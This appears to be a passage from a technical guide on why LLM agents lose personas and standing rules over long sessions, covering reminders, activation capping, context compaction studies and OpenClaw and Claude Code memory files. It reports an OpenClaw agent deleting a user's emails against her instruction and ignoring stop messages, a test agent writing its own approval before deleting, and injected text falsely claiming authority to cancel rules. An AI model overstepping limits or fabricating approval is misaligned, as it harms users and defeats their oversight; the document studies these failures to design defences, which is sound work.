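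Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder when the researchers pooled all the data (p = 0.008). The difference was about the same size for the moderate and the strong persona, but it wasn't significant for either alone. With the moderate persona, short reminders did not significantly slow the decline, possibly because a general instruction to stay in character isn't enough when the character is subtle.

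The 87% figure for behaviour-specific instructions covers only the period after the second rating, and by then the scores had already fallen steeply. Over the whole conversation, these models lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 lost without reminders. The monitor also worked from the same 18 items that the judges used to score the result, so part of the gain may come from coaching the model for the test. The condition combined a second model, a look at the recent conversation and a list of measured deviations, so the study can't separate their effects.

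A stable score also doesn't mean that the persona is right. The monitor's target was the model's own behaviour in the first four turns, so if the model began by playing the student as a caricature, it would have received instructions to keep doing so.

Each reminder appeared as a message just before the model's next reply, and the harness then removed it. On the static schedule, scores fell by about five points over stretches without a reminder and barely changed over stretches with one. This comparison slightly exaggerates the reminders' effect, because the stretches without one include the steep initial drop. In separate runs, using five scheduled reminders instead of three made only a slight difference.

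### Prohibitions and positive instructions

The email rule in the office assistant's block is a prohibition, and prohibitions may weaken faster than other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares prohibitions with requirements in 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers, at six conversation depths. In the main result, Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, while it followed requirements 100% of the time throughout.

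There are two explanations for the gap. One is that each time a model follows a positive instruction, such as ending every answer with a reference number, it leaves an example in the history. Later replies can copy these examples even if the original instruction has lost influence, whereas following a rule against bullet points leaves nothing to copy. The other explanation is attention dilution. By turn 25, 23 turns of other text separate a prohibition in turn 2 from the model's next reply.

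*Omission Constraints Decay* favours dilution as the main reason that prohibitions weaken. It argues that copying alone can't explain why the decay grows with depth and differs from model to model. It leaves open whether copying is why models keep following positive instructions, because the experiment can't separate the two effects. Since the decay varies between models, the figures of 73% and 33%, which come from one model, don't establish that prohibitions decay faster than positive instructions in models generally.

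If copying matters, a developer could turn some prohibitions into positive steps. "Never email anyone outside the company" might become "Before each email, state the recipient's domain and confirm that it is ours." Every email would then add another example of the check to the history. This is an inference from the proposed mechanism and would need testing. Even if it worked, blocking forbidden messages in the email tool's code would be safer.

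### A persona record that changes every ten turns

The system in *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which simulates individual people, rewrites the persona text as the conversation goes on, rather than repeating existing text as a reminder does. It keeps a structured record, called a memory anchor, of the character's identity, way of speaking, values, limits on behaviour and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a separate memory writer updates the anchor using the old version, the recent dialogue and any personality traits that the character is supposed to keep. The model then receives the new anchor and the latest turns instead of the whole conversation.

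In the first test, models played eight fictional roles in 100-turn dialogues, and another model rated how faithful they were to their roles from 1 to 5. The refreshed version scored 4.48 overall, and the static version scored 3.61. The largest gain was in style, from 3.47 to 4.38.

In the second test, seven agents played 100 turns of Werewolf, a game of accusation and bluffing. Lin and colleagues measured how far each agent's personality traits moved from their targets, so lower numbers are better.

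| Model | Refreshed anchor | Static prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | 0.024 |

Three of the four models drifted less with the refreshed anchor, and one drifted slightly more. But neither test isolates the effect of the refresh. The static version had a fixed persona prompt and the full history, while the refreshed version had a different kind of persona record and a much shorter history. Cutting the old turns might account for some or all of the gain, since it removes both text that dilutes the persona and old replies that the model could copy. To find out, Lin and colleagues would have to test the same anchor without updates and with the same short history.

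Updating the anchor also carries a risk that a fixed prompt avoids. The memory writer is supposed to add newly expressed beliefs and preferences, so if the character has begun to drift, the writer may record the drifted behaviour as new information, and every later call will then include it. For the office assistant, a rewrite after turn 80 might note that the assistant greets people warmly. The trait constraints should limit this risk for characters that have them.

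### The default persona inside the model

*The Assistant Axis* uses a model's activations to measure drift from its default persona, not from an assigned one. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and at each layer they form a long vector. The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models whose activations they could read.

To find the default character in these vectors, the researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded the answers that didn't express the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for that role. They also averaged the activations over answers to the same questions without a role, which gave a vector for the default Assistant.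 The Assistant axis is the direction from the average role vector to the default Assistant vector.

A separate statistical analysis looked for the direction in which the role vectors differ most, and found a similar direction in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie towards the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts lie towards the other. When the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models became more likely to speak as someone else. For example, when prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

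The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in place, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

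This drift seems to depend more on what the user is currently asking for than on the length of the conversation. The latest user message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Qwen, for example, began in the role of an insider-trading broker and moved back towards the Assistant after a series of ordinary how-to questions. Attention decay would instead predict a loss that builds up over many turns. The two findings are compatible because these models had no system prompt from which attention could drift. Together, they mean that a long session of routine office work and a short one with a distressed user call for different precautions.

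The paper's remedy, activation capping, keeps activations from moving too far from the Assistant end:

```
h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)
```

Here *h* is the activation vector at one layer, *v* is the Assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along that axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of *v* and raises the position to 5.

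The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a harmful persona. Scores on four tests of ability stayed about the same. When the researchers replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, the capped model was more careful and suggested contact with other people.

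The main experiments compare capped models with uncapped ones, so they don't show whether capping works better than a reminder or a rewritten system prompt. Capping works on every token, however long the conversation, and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But it requires control over the model's internal computations, and it holds the model near its default character. By turn 80, the office assistant had become more like a typical friendly chatbot, so capping would do nothing to restore its dry manner and might work against it. A prompt can describe any persona the operator wants, though the model may follow it less and less as the conversation goes on.

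### What a block that never changes can do

A read-only persona block protects the persona text from being dropped or changed, but it should do no better than the system prompts in these experiments at keeping the text's influence from weakening. Although the block is inserted at every call, the model reads only one copy of it, near the start of the call, followed by a history that keeps growing.

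The reminders that slowed drift came at the end of the context, just before the next reply. A harness could do the same with a memory block by keeping the block where it is and adding a temporary copy after the latest messages. Copying the office assistant's three blocks would add 150 to 200 tokens to a call of 40,000 and leave the cached text before the copy unchanged. Since adaptive timing showed no clear benefit, a fixed schedule is a reasonable place to start.

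The reminder's content could matter more than its timing. The harness might count the sentences in the assistant's last few replies and, if they were too long, add: "Your recent answers ran to a paragraph. Reply in one or two sentences." That needs only a few lines of code. Spotting unwanted pleasantries would probably take a second model as a monitor, and somebody would have to check its results against what the office manager means by "dry".

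## Rules that disappear when the history is summarised

A reminder can strengthen an instruction only while the harness still has the wording, and compaction may remove a rule that a user typed into the chat.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw on a Mac mini to sort her email. She told it in the chat to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows it running commands to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue sent four messages from her phone in three minutes, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW". None worked, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. By then the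 agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to her, and according to AIChief, TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened. Neither Yue nor the OpenClaw project seems to have published a technical post-mortem or a request log like the one that helped settle Paul's case.

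Her account is plausible, but the agent's later answer complicates it. Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered that it needed her approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the answer: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is poor evidence that the rule was in the context of an earlier call, because her question repeated the rule and the model could have agreed without any other record of it.

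In a reply included in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in OpenClaw's instruction files, but that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. If such a line remained in a file that OpenClaw reloads, it would have outlasted the chat instruction meant to restrain it.

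### The same failure in a test inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The mailbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, using the same summarisation prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then typed "Keep going" or something similar and never approved a deletion.

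| Stage | Sessions with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted something in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. Wang and colleagues also had no run that went past 100,000 tokens with its history intact, so some of the deletions may have happened because the agent had reached a later stage of the job.

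The 13 sessions in the last row are harder to explain by compaction, because the rule was in the user's latest message. In one failure, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

### ConstraintRot

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested a wider range of rules with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each episode starts with a rule, continues with harmless work that fills the context, and ends with a request that would break the rule. One of the nine tasks closely resembles the office assistant's. Its rule forbids email to outside domains, and the final request is to send one. A program checks the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient at an outside domain.

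Seven models did each task three times under each condition, for 27 episodes per model and condition. No model broke the rule when it was in the full history. After one compaction, the violation rate across all seven models was 30%, compared with 47% when the agents had never received a rule. Compaction therefore removed roughly two thirds of the rule's effect.

| Model | Violations, no rule given | Violations, rule given and history compacted |
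|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule, by six and three episodes respectively. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule against it. That may be right, but both gaps are small.

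To test whether the missing text was responsible, Chen had another language model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 contexts that contained it, while the violation rate was 38% in the 315 that didn't. A follow-up with GLM-5.1 gives more direct evidence that the omission caused the violations. The model broke no rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that left out the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

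Chen also separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. Each figure below is a violation rate over 15 episodes.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked immune in the main test only because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in about half the episodes. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. This is slightly overstated, because Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. But the summariser clearly matters a great deal, and an operator who switches to a cheaper one may weaken the agent's rules without changing the agent's model.

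Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the 30% figure isn't a forecast for any particular product. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries containing the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In another test, violations increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

### Local policies and learned norms

Five of the nine tasks use local policies that a model could not guess, such as a $100 spending limit or a rule that all email must be in English. The other four use norms that models usually follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the local policies but only 6 for the norms, and two of the norms showed no increase. The ban on outside email had one of the largest increases, at 62 points.

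Training explains the difference, since a model that has learned to protect social security numbers will do so whether or not the summary mentions them. As a result, a harness that loses every local rule its operator has written might still pass a safety test that covers only well-known harms.

### Where the harness keeps the rule

Chen then gave agents running on three models the same five local policies through different channels and compacted the context each time.

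| Where the rule was | Added violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserves | 0 |
| User's instruction in the chat | 50 |
| Memory entry carried in the history | 45 |
| Tool output | 33 |

The memory entry did almost as badly as the chat instruction. In this test the entry was part of the conversation history, so the harness summarised it along with everything else. A memory block is kept outside the history, so it should behave like the system message, although Chen didn't test Letta. Storing a rule protects it only if the harness puts the stored text back into the context after compaction.

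A rule retrieved from MemGPT's archival memory can be lost in compaction, just as Chen's memory entries can, because the search result is added to the history. The rule would still be in the database, but the agent would have to search for it again.

After deleting the emails, Yue's agent wrote her approval rule into `MEMORY.md`, one of OpenClaw's memory files. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the file's contents as effectively surviving compaction. This is true to the extent that OpenClaw reloads them afterwards.

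Chen found the same weakness in components that developers already use. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 episodes and GLM in 70%. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke them every time, because the component dropped the oldest message, which contained the rule. Keeping the oldest turn as well as the newest ones prevented all violations, but this depends on the rule being in the oldest turn, as it is in ConstraintRot. The office manager gave her rule on turn 3, so a harness that kept only the first turn and the newest ones would have lost it.

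### Pinning and its limits

Chen's remedy is pinning. The harness copies each rule into a separate buffer that compaction doesn't change, and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. It also checks at each step that the rule is still in the context. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

An agent that refused every request would also have a violation rate of zero, so Chen tested the agents on seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of 84 such requests, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their full history. Chen thinks a pinned rule may help the model tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. But the gap is only seven or eight requests, so it is safer to conclude only that pinning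 didn't make the agents overcautious.

Someone or something has to recognise a rule before the harness can pin it. Recognising a rule is easy when it is a policy in its own document but harder when it is a sentence in the middle of a chat. Wang and colleagues automated this step with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It checks each user message for instructions meant to last and adds a one-sentence version of each to a list, which the harness appends to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of rules survived, depending on the type of session. In a test with two possible answers per question, agents picked the one that followed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

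This is a looser form of pinning, because the small model rephrases the rule. The model also missed more rules about actions than rules of any other type, and those are the rules that prevent unwanted deletions and emails. The update step only adds to the list, so if the manager later withdrew her email rule, the old sentence would remain, perhaps next to a new one that contradicts it.

Telling the summariser to keep every user rule is simpler than storing the rules in a separate list, but it worked less well. On long chats, the hardest of the three datasets, this instruction raised rule survival to at most 38%, compared with 90% for the separate list.

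Chen also showed that an attacker who can place text in an agent's context can deliberately make a rule more likely to disappear. Pinning prevented violations in those tests too. It was less effective against messages that falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the rule, which raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned text as something the conversation could not override reduced this only to 10%. The model receives genuine and false instructions as text in the same context, so Chen argues that real policy changes need to come through a separate, trusted channel.

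### Good scores with missing rules

Coding agents still finish long jobs, although compaction has been routine for some time. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* how agents can perform well while losing their rules. They ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, on benchmarks for reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They set compaction to start at different thresholds, ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

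Starting compaction earlier made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive, and its score on research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction started early. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to show whether the setting mattered.

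In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program that it may run but whose source code it doesn't have. The first message contains three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. Salle and colleagues had another model check every summary for these rules. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the summary after the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth, even though the summarisation prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

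Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules and never all three. GPT-5.4's left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73. Salle and colleagues attribute the rise in omissions over a run to each summary building on an earlier one that had already lost rules. That must explain part of the rise, but some of it probably reflects a changing mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude and so account for more of the later summaries.

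The scores remain high because most of what the agent needs is on disk. After compaction it can reread its code, run the tests and see what is left to do, but the ban on internet access isn't in any of those files. This suggests that memory blocks should hold text the agent could not recover from its own work, such as a prohibition. A list of finished files can go in the summary, which is less dependable, because the agent can rebuild the list.

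### What survives in real sessions

Salle and colleagues also examined SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between people and agents. From 44 sessions with at least one compaction, they extracted 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began, and checked whether the next summary kept them.

| Type of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build or how it should behave | 6.2% |
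| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What not to change or do | 36.8% |
| All instructions, including other types | 19% |

A request for a new button usually survived summarisation, while a request to pause for review or leave a file alone was about six times as likely to disappear. The overall loss was 24.5% under a second, stricter judging model, but the broad pattern was the same.

Even a 19% loss compounds over repeated compactions. If each compaction kept 81% of the remaining rules, independently of the last, 53% would be left after three compactions and 35% after five. The real decline may be slower, because a rule included in one summary could be easier to keep in the next.

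Wang and colleagues report a much lower survival rate of 17% on their own test suite, called CONPACT in the current version of their paper and COMPINT in other work. They wrote 15 rules, such as using metric units or drafting emails without sending them, and placed one near the start of each long session. They then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a reader could recover the rule from the summary. Its verdicts matched a human's on all 50 examples the human checked.

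The 17% is an average of very different results. A method that keeps only the last five turns lost essentially every rule, while GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% on one dataset and as few as 6.7% on another. The rules were also unrelated to the work around them, whereas users in SWE-chat mostly gave instructions about the code in front of them, which a summary of the work would be more likely to mention. Relevance isn't the whole explanation, though, because no method kept more than 28.6% when Wang and colleagues tested 126 real constraints from GitHub issues. Their summarisers for this test were mostly smaller open models, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

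A rule's position also affected whether it survived. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summarisation prompt, a rule in the first message of a tool-using session survived 36% of the time, compared with 80% for a rule in the last message. Rules in longer histories were less likely to survive too. The summaries stayed at about the same few hundred words whether the history was 10,000 or 100,000 tokens long, so a longer history left less room for each rule. The office manager's rule was at a disadvantage on both counts because it was given on turn 3 and summarised on turn 120.

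Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation. In the same kind of session, introducing a rule as "an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions. Both methods are much less effective than keeping the rule outside the history.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent does not always break a rule that its summary leaves out. Salle and colleagues studied ProgramBench runs in which the agent had broken no rule before the first compaction. For each summary and each rule, they checked whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. Agents did so in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had omitted the rule (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 where it had kept the rule (0.3%). In SWE-chat, counting only instructions that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary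 had omitted (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%).

Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28), and Salle and colleagues don't claim that the missing rules caused the violations. Compaction can't have been the main cause of Claude Opus 4.6's violations on ProgramBench, because 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs had broken a rule before any compaction.

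When Salle and colleagues gave rule-breaking runs a score of zero, average scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while scores without this penalty stayed level. Compaction may have caused the agent to lose rules, but runs with more compactions are also longer and give the agent more chances to break one.

These weak results are compatible with ConstraintRot because the two studies measure different things. Every ConstraintRot episode ends with a request that the rule forbids, so a missing rule is tested immediately. In ordinary work, a missing rule may never be tested, and half of the missing SWE-chat instructions never became relevant again. The risk from a lost rule therefore depends on how often the rule applies and how much damage a single violation does. A lost preference for metric units might cause a small annoyance every day. The office's lost email rule applied only once,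 on turn 131, but breaking it that one time was enough to do harm.

### Enforcing rules in code

A check in the email tool's code still works when the model has lost the rule. The same approach could cover other rules, because Chen's grading program detected violations by reading the agent's tool call. A harness could run much the same check before the call takes effect, for example by comparing a price with the spending limit.

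The delete tool in the test inbox worked without the user's approval. Repeating the rule in the user's latest message cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, but requiring approval for each deletion would have cut it to zero, since the agent had no other way to delete an email.

Yue's agent was running commands in a terminal, so a check on one dedicated delete tool might not have stopped it. Email credentials that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have been more reliable. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters also told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command that stops the agent when the user sends only the word "stop". None of her four messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone. If the commenters were right, the safeguard depended on wording that a user in a panic was unlikely to guess.

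On ProgramBench, all 26 violations after a first compaction broke the ban on internet access, so cutting off the network would have prevented them. The rule that the program must be the agent's own work is much harder to enforce with a technical block. Salle and colleagues searched for signs of cheating with simple text patterns, but they expected most matches to be false alarms and had a language model read them in context. A harness that blocked every match would have interrupted a lot of legitimate work.

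Many other rules require judgement or govern behaviour that involves no tool call. Wang and colleagues' set includes restating the user's question in one's own words and citing primary sources instead of secondary ones. A program can check whether a restatement is present, but can't easily check whether it is accurate. A second model could judge such cases, but it would require extra calls and make mistakes of its own.

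Somebody also has to code the check in advance. The office manager's rule on turn 3 didn't change any code, so she or a developer would have had to add the restriction to the email tool, with an exception for the accountant. A ban on outside email is worth that effort. The rule should also stay in the read-only rules block so that the assistant can explain to the intern why it won't send the client list. If the assistant saw only an error message, it might look for another way to send the list.

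## OpenClaw and Claude Code: persona and instructions in files

OpenClaw and Claude Code keep personas and standing instructions in plain-text Markdown files, which a person can open in any editor, copy to another computer and compare across versions. The harness puts their text into the context. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, written by a maintainer of the project, tells users to put lasting rules in files rather than in the chat. This advice is sound but incomplete, because each harness has several files, and some reach the model less often than others.

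### OpenClaw's workspace

An OpenClaw agent has a directory, the workspace, for its own files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the purpose of each one.

| File | Contents | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Operating instructions, rules and priorities | Every session |
| `SOUL.md` | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| `IDENTITY.md` | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji | Every session |
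| `USER.md` | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, if the file exists |
| `MEMORY.md` | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | The main private session only, if the file exists |
| Daily logs in `memory/` | Detailed notes, one file per day | Mostly when the agent searches or opens them |

The office assistant's persona block would become `SOUL.md`, its email rule would go in `AGENTS.md`, and the office address would go in `MEMORY.md`. Notes on how the manager likes her answers would go in `USER.md`. OpenClaw recommends writing these notes as current directives without dates, such as "Give totals before details", and keeping the history of her preferences in the daily logs.

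The user can edit the files on a settings page. By default the agent can edit them too, because its file tools operate in the workspace directory.

The last column of the table matters most for prohibitions. After the inbox incident, Yue's agent wrote its approval rule into `MEMORY.md`. Under OpenClaw's current guidance, that file belongs only in the main private session, so the agent wouldn't have the rule if a colleague gave it a task in a group chat. Sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a job, wouldn't have it either. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, they receive only `AGENTS.md` and `TOOLS.md`, a file of notes on local tools that newer versions keep as a section of `AGENTS.md`. A ban on deleting or sending email therefore belongs in `AGENTS.md`.

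Sub-agents don't receive `SOUL.md` either. This makes little difference when a sub-agent is adding up invoices, but one that drafts a reply to a customer will write it without the persona.

### What the harness inserts and what it cuts

By default, OpenClaw inserts the workspace files into the system prompt on every turn. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes two other settings. With `continuation-skip`, the harness can leave the files out of turns that follow a completed reply, but still includes them on heartbeat runs and on retries after compaction. With `never`, it always leaves them out, which suits developers who build the whole prompt themselves.

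An operator might choose `continuation-skip` to save tokens, but the result resembles the fault in Paul's case, where every turn after the first ran without the persona. The saving may also be small because OpenClaw places the files in the part of the prompt that changes least, which providers can cache.

The harness also limits how much of each file it inserts. The default limits are 20,000 characters per file, up from 12,000, and 60,000 for all files together. `USER.md` has its own limit of 4,000 characters. If a file is too long, the harness gives the model a shortened copy and leaves the file on disk unchanged.

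OpenClaw then adds a notice that some files were cut and that the model should read them directly. The notice omits the names of the files and the amount of missing text, so the model has to open several files to find the gap or else work without the missing text. The operator can run `/context list` to compare each file's full size with the size of the inserted copy.

Cutting a file can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose the office assistant's instructions include "Send invoices to the accountant, but only after the manager approves them." If the cut falls after "accountant", the model receives the instruction without the condition. OpenClaw avoids this for the personal `USER.md` files that each person can have on an installation with several identified users. If one of these files exceeds the limit, the harness omits it entirely, with a warning, according to OpenClaw's *User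 model*.

If a file is missing, the harness inserts a marker in its place and continues. If someone deleted `SOUL.md` by accident, the office assistant would still answer questions and book rooms, so the first sign of the problem might be chattier replies.

### Saving notes before compaction

Before OpenClaw compacts a conversation, it can run an extra turn that tells the model to write to disk anything worth keeping. OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush* explains that this "flush" uses a private copy of the conversation. The user doesn't see the exchange, and it never enters the real history.

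In OpenClaw's example, the model has a window of 32,768 tokens. The harness keeps 8,192 in reserve, so compaction starts at 24,576. The flush starts 4,000 tokens earlier, at 20,576.

VelvetShark advises users to check that the flush is on and has enough room to trigger. The default margin is small compared with some tool results. In contexts above 200,000 tokens, OpenClaw allows a single result of up to 64,000 characters, or roughly 13,000 tokens at five characters per token. One long document could push the conversation past both thresholds at once.

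The flush relies on the model to decide what to save, a weakness it shares with MemGPT's memory warning. It also has its own weakness, because the notes typically go into the daily log, which OpenClaw doesn't insert into the context on ordinary turns. If the flush saved the office assistant's rule about outside email there, the rule would stay out of the context until the agent searched for it, like a rule in MemGPT's archival memory.

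Starting a new session helps only a little. OpenClaw can add recent logs to the first turn, but its documented settings limit them to 1,200 characters per file and 2,800 in total. For the rule to reach every session, somebody has to move it from the log to `AGENTS.md`.

After compaction, the harness also inserts an excerpt of up to 1,800 characters from `AGENTS.md`. By default, the full file is in the system prompt too, so the excerpt repeats some of its rules.

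OpenClaw skips the flush on heartbeat turns, in sessions that run through a separate command-line agent, and when the workspace is read-only. An operator can also assign the flush to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one. Chen's experiments with summarisers suggest testing that model first, since a model that writes poor summaries may also choose poor notes.

### CLAUDE.md and automatic memory

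In Claude Code, people write instructions in `CLAUDE.md` files, and Claude keeps its own notes in a separate directory that Anthropic calls auto memory. This separation is a convention, since Claude will also edit `CLAUDE.md` if the user asks.

A session can draw on several `CLAUDE.md` files. An organisation can install one for everyone on a machine, a user can keep a personal one for all projects, and a project can have its own. At launch, Claude Code loads the `CLAUDE.md` files in the current directory and in every directory above it. It loads one in a subdirectory only when Claude first works with another file there.

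OpenClaw puts its workspace files in the system prompt, whereas Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message right after the system prompt. This position may affect how closely the model follows the instructions. Claude Code also has an option that appends text to the system prompt, but Anthropic recommends it mainly for scripts because the user has to pass it at launch.

After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's root `CLAUDE.md` from disk and inserts it again. It reloads `CLAUDE.md` files in subdirectories, and rules tied to particular kinds of file, only when Claude next opens a file that triggers them.

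A rule in a subdirectory's `CLAUDE.md` can be missing when Claude needs it. Suppose a team keeps the rule "Never run a migration on the live database" in a `CLAUDE.md` inside the `database` directory. Claude reads the rule while editing a file there, and then the harness compacts the conversation. If Claude next runs a migration command from the project root, it hasn't opened any file that would reload the rule. The rule should be in the root `CLAUDE.md`, because an agent can break it without first opening a file in `database`.

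Auto memory loads less reliably still. Claude decides during a session what would be useful later and saves four kinds of notes:

- the user's role and preferences
- corrections and approaches the user has confirmed
- facts about ongoing work, such as deadlines
- pointers to outside information, such as an issue tracker

Each note has its own file, and an index called `MEMORY.md` lists the notes. Only the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first, load at the start of a conversation. Claude opens individual notes when it judges it needs them.

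After Claude edits the index, the harness checks its size. If the index is nearly full, Claude gets a reminder to shorten it. If it is over the limit, the edit is still saved, but Claude gets an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because the next session won't load anything past the limit.

The user's wording determines where Claude Code saves an instruction. "Remember that we use pnpm" creates an auto memory note, while "Add this to CLAUDE.md" changes the instruction file. "Remember never to push to the main branch" may therefore become one line in an index and a fuller note that Claude may not open. Auto memory also stays on one machine, and most sub-agents don't receive the main agent's notes. As in OpenClaw, a standing instruction is safer in the file where people write rules than in the agent's own notes.

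### When files conflict

Claude Code joins all the instruction files it loads into one text, from the most general to the most specific. According to Anthropic's current documentation, neither personal nor project rules override the other, so Claude may follow either when they conflict. According to an earlier version, files higher in the hierarchy took precedence.

Suppose a company's central `CLAUDE.md` file has a rule against uploading logs to outside services, while a project's file has an instruction to post error logs to a public website. The model receives both. Developers can't exclude the central file with the setting that excludes other `CLAUDE.md` files, but this only keeps the company's rule in the context and doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow it. To make sure no agent uploads the logs, the company has to block the action in its managed settings, which the software enforces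 regardless of the model's output.

An apparent conflict between instructions can come from a file that Claude Code never loaded. Many coding tools read project rules from `AGENTS.md`, but by default Claude Code reads that file only if there is no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the current directory or above it. If a developer creates a `CLAUDE.local.md` to record one private preference, Claude Code stops reading the team's `AGENTS.md` in that developer's sessions and so appears to ignore the team's rules. The `/memory` command lists the files that loaded, and a setting makes Claude Code read both kinds of file.

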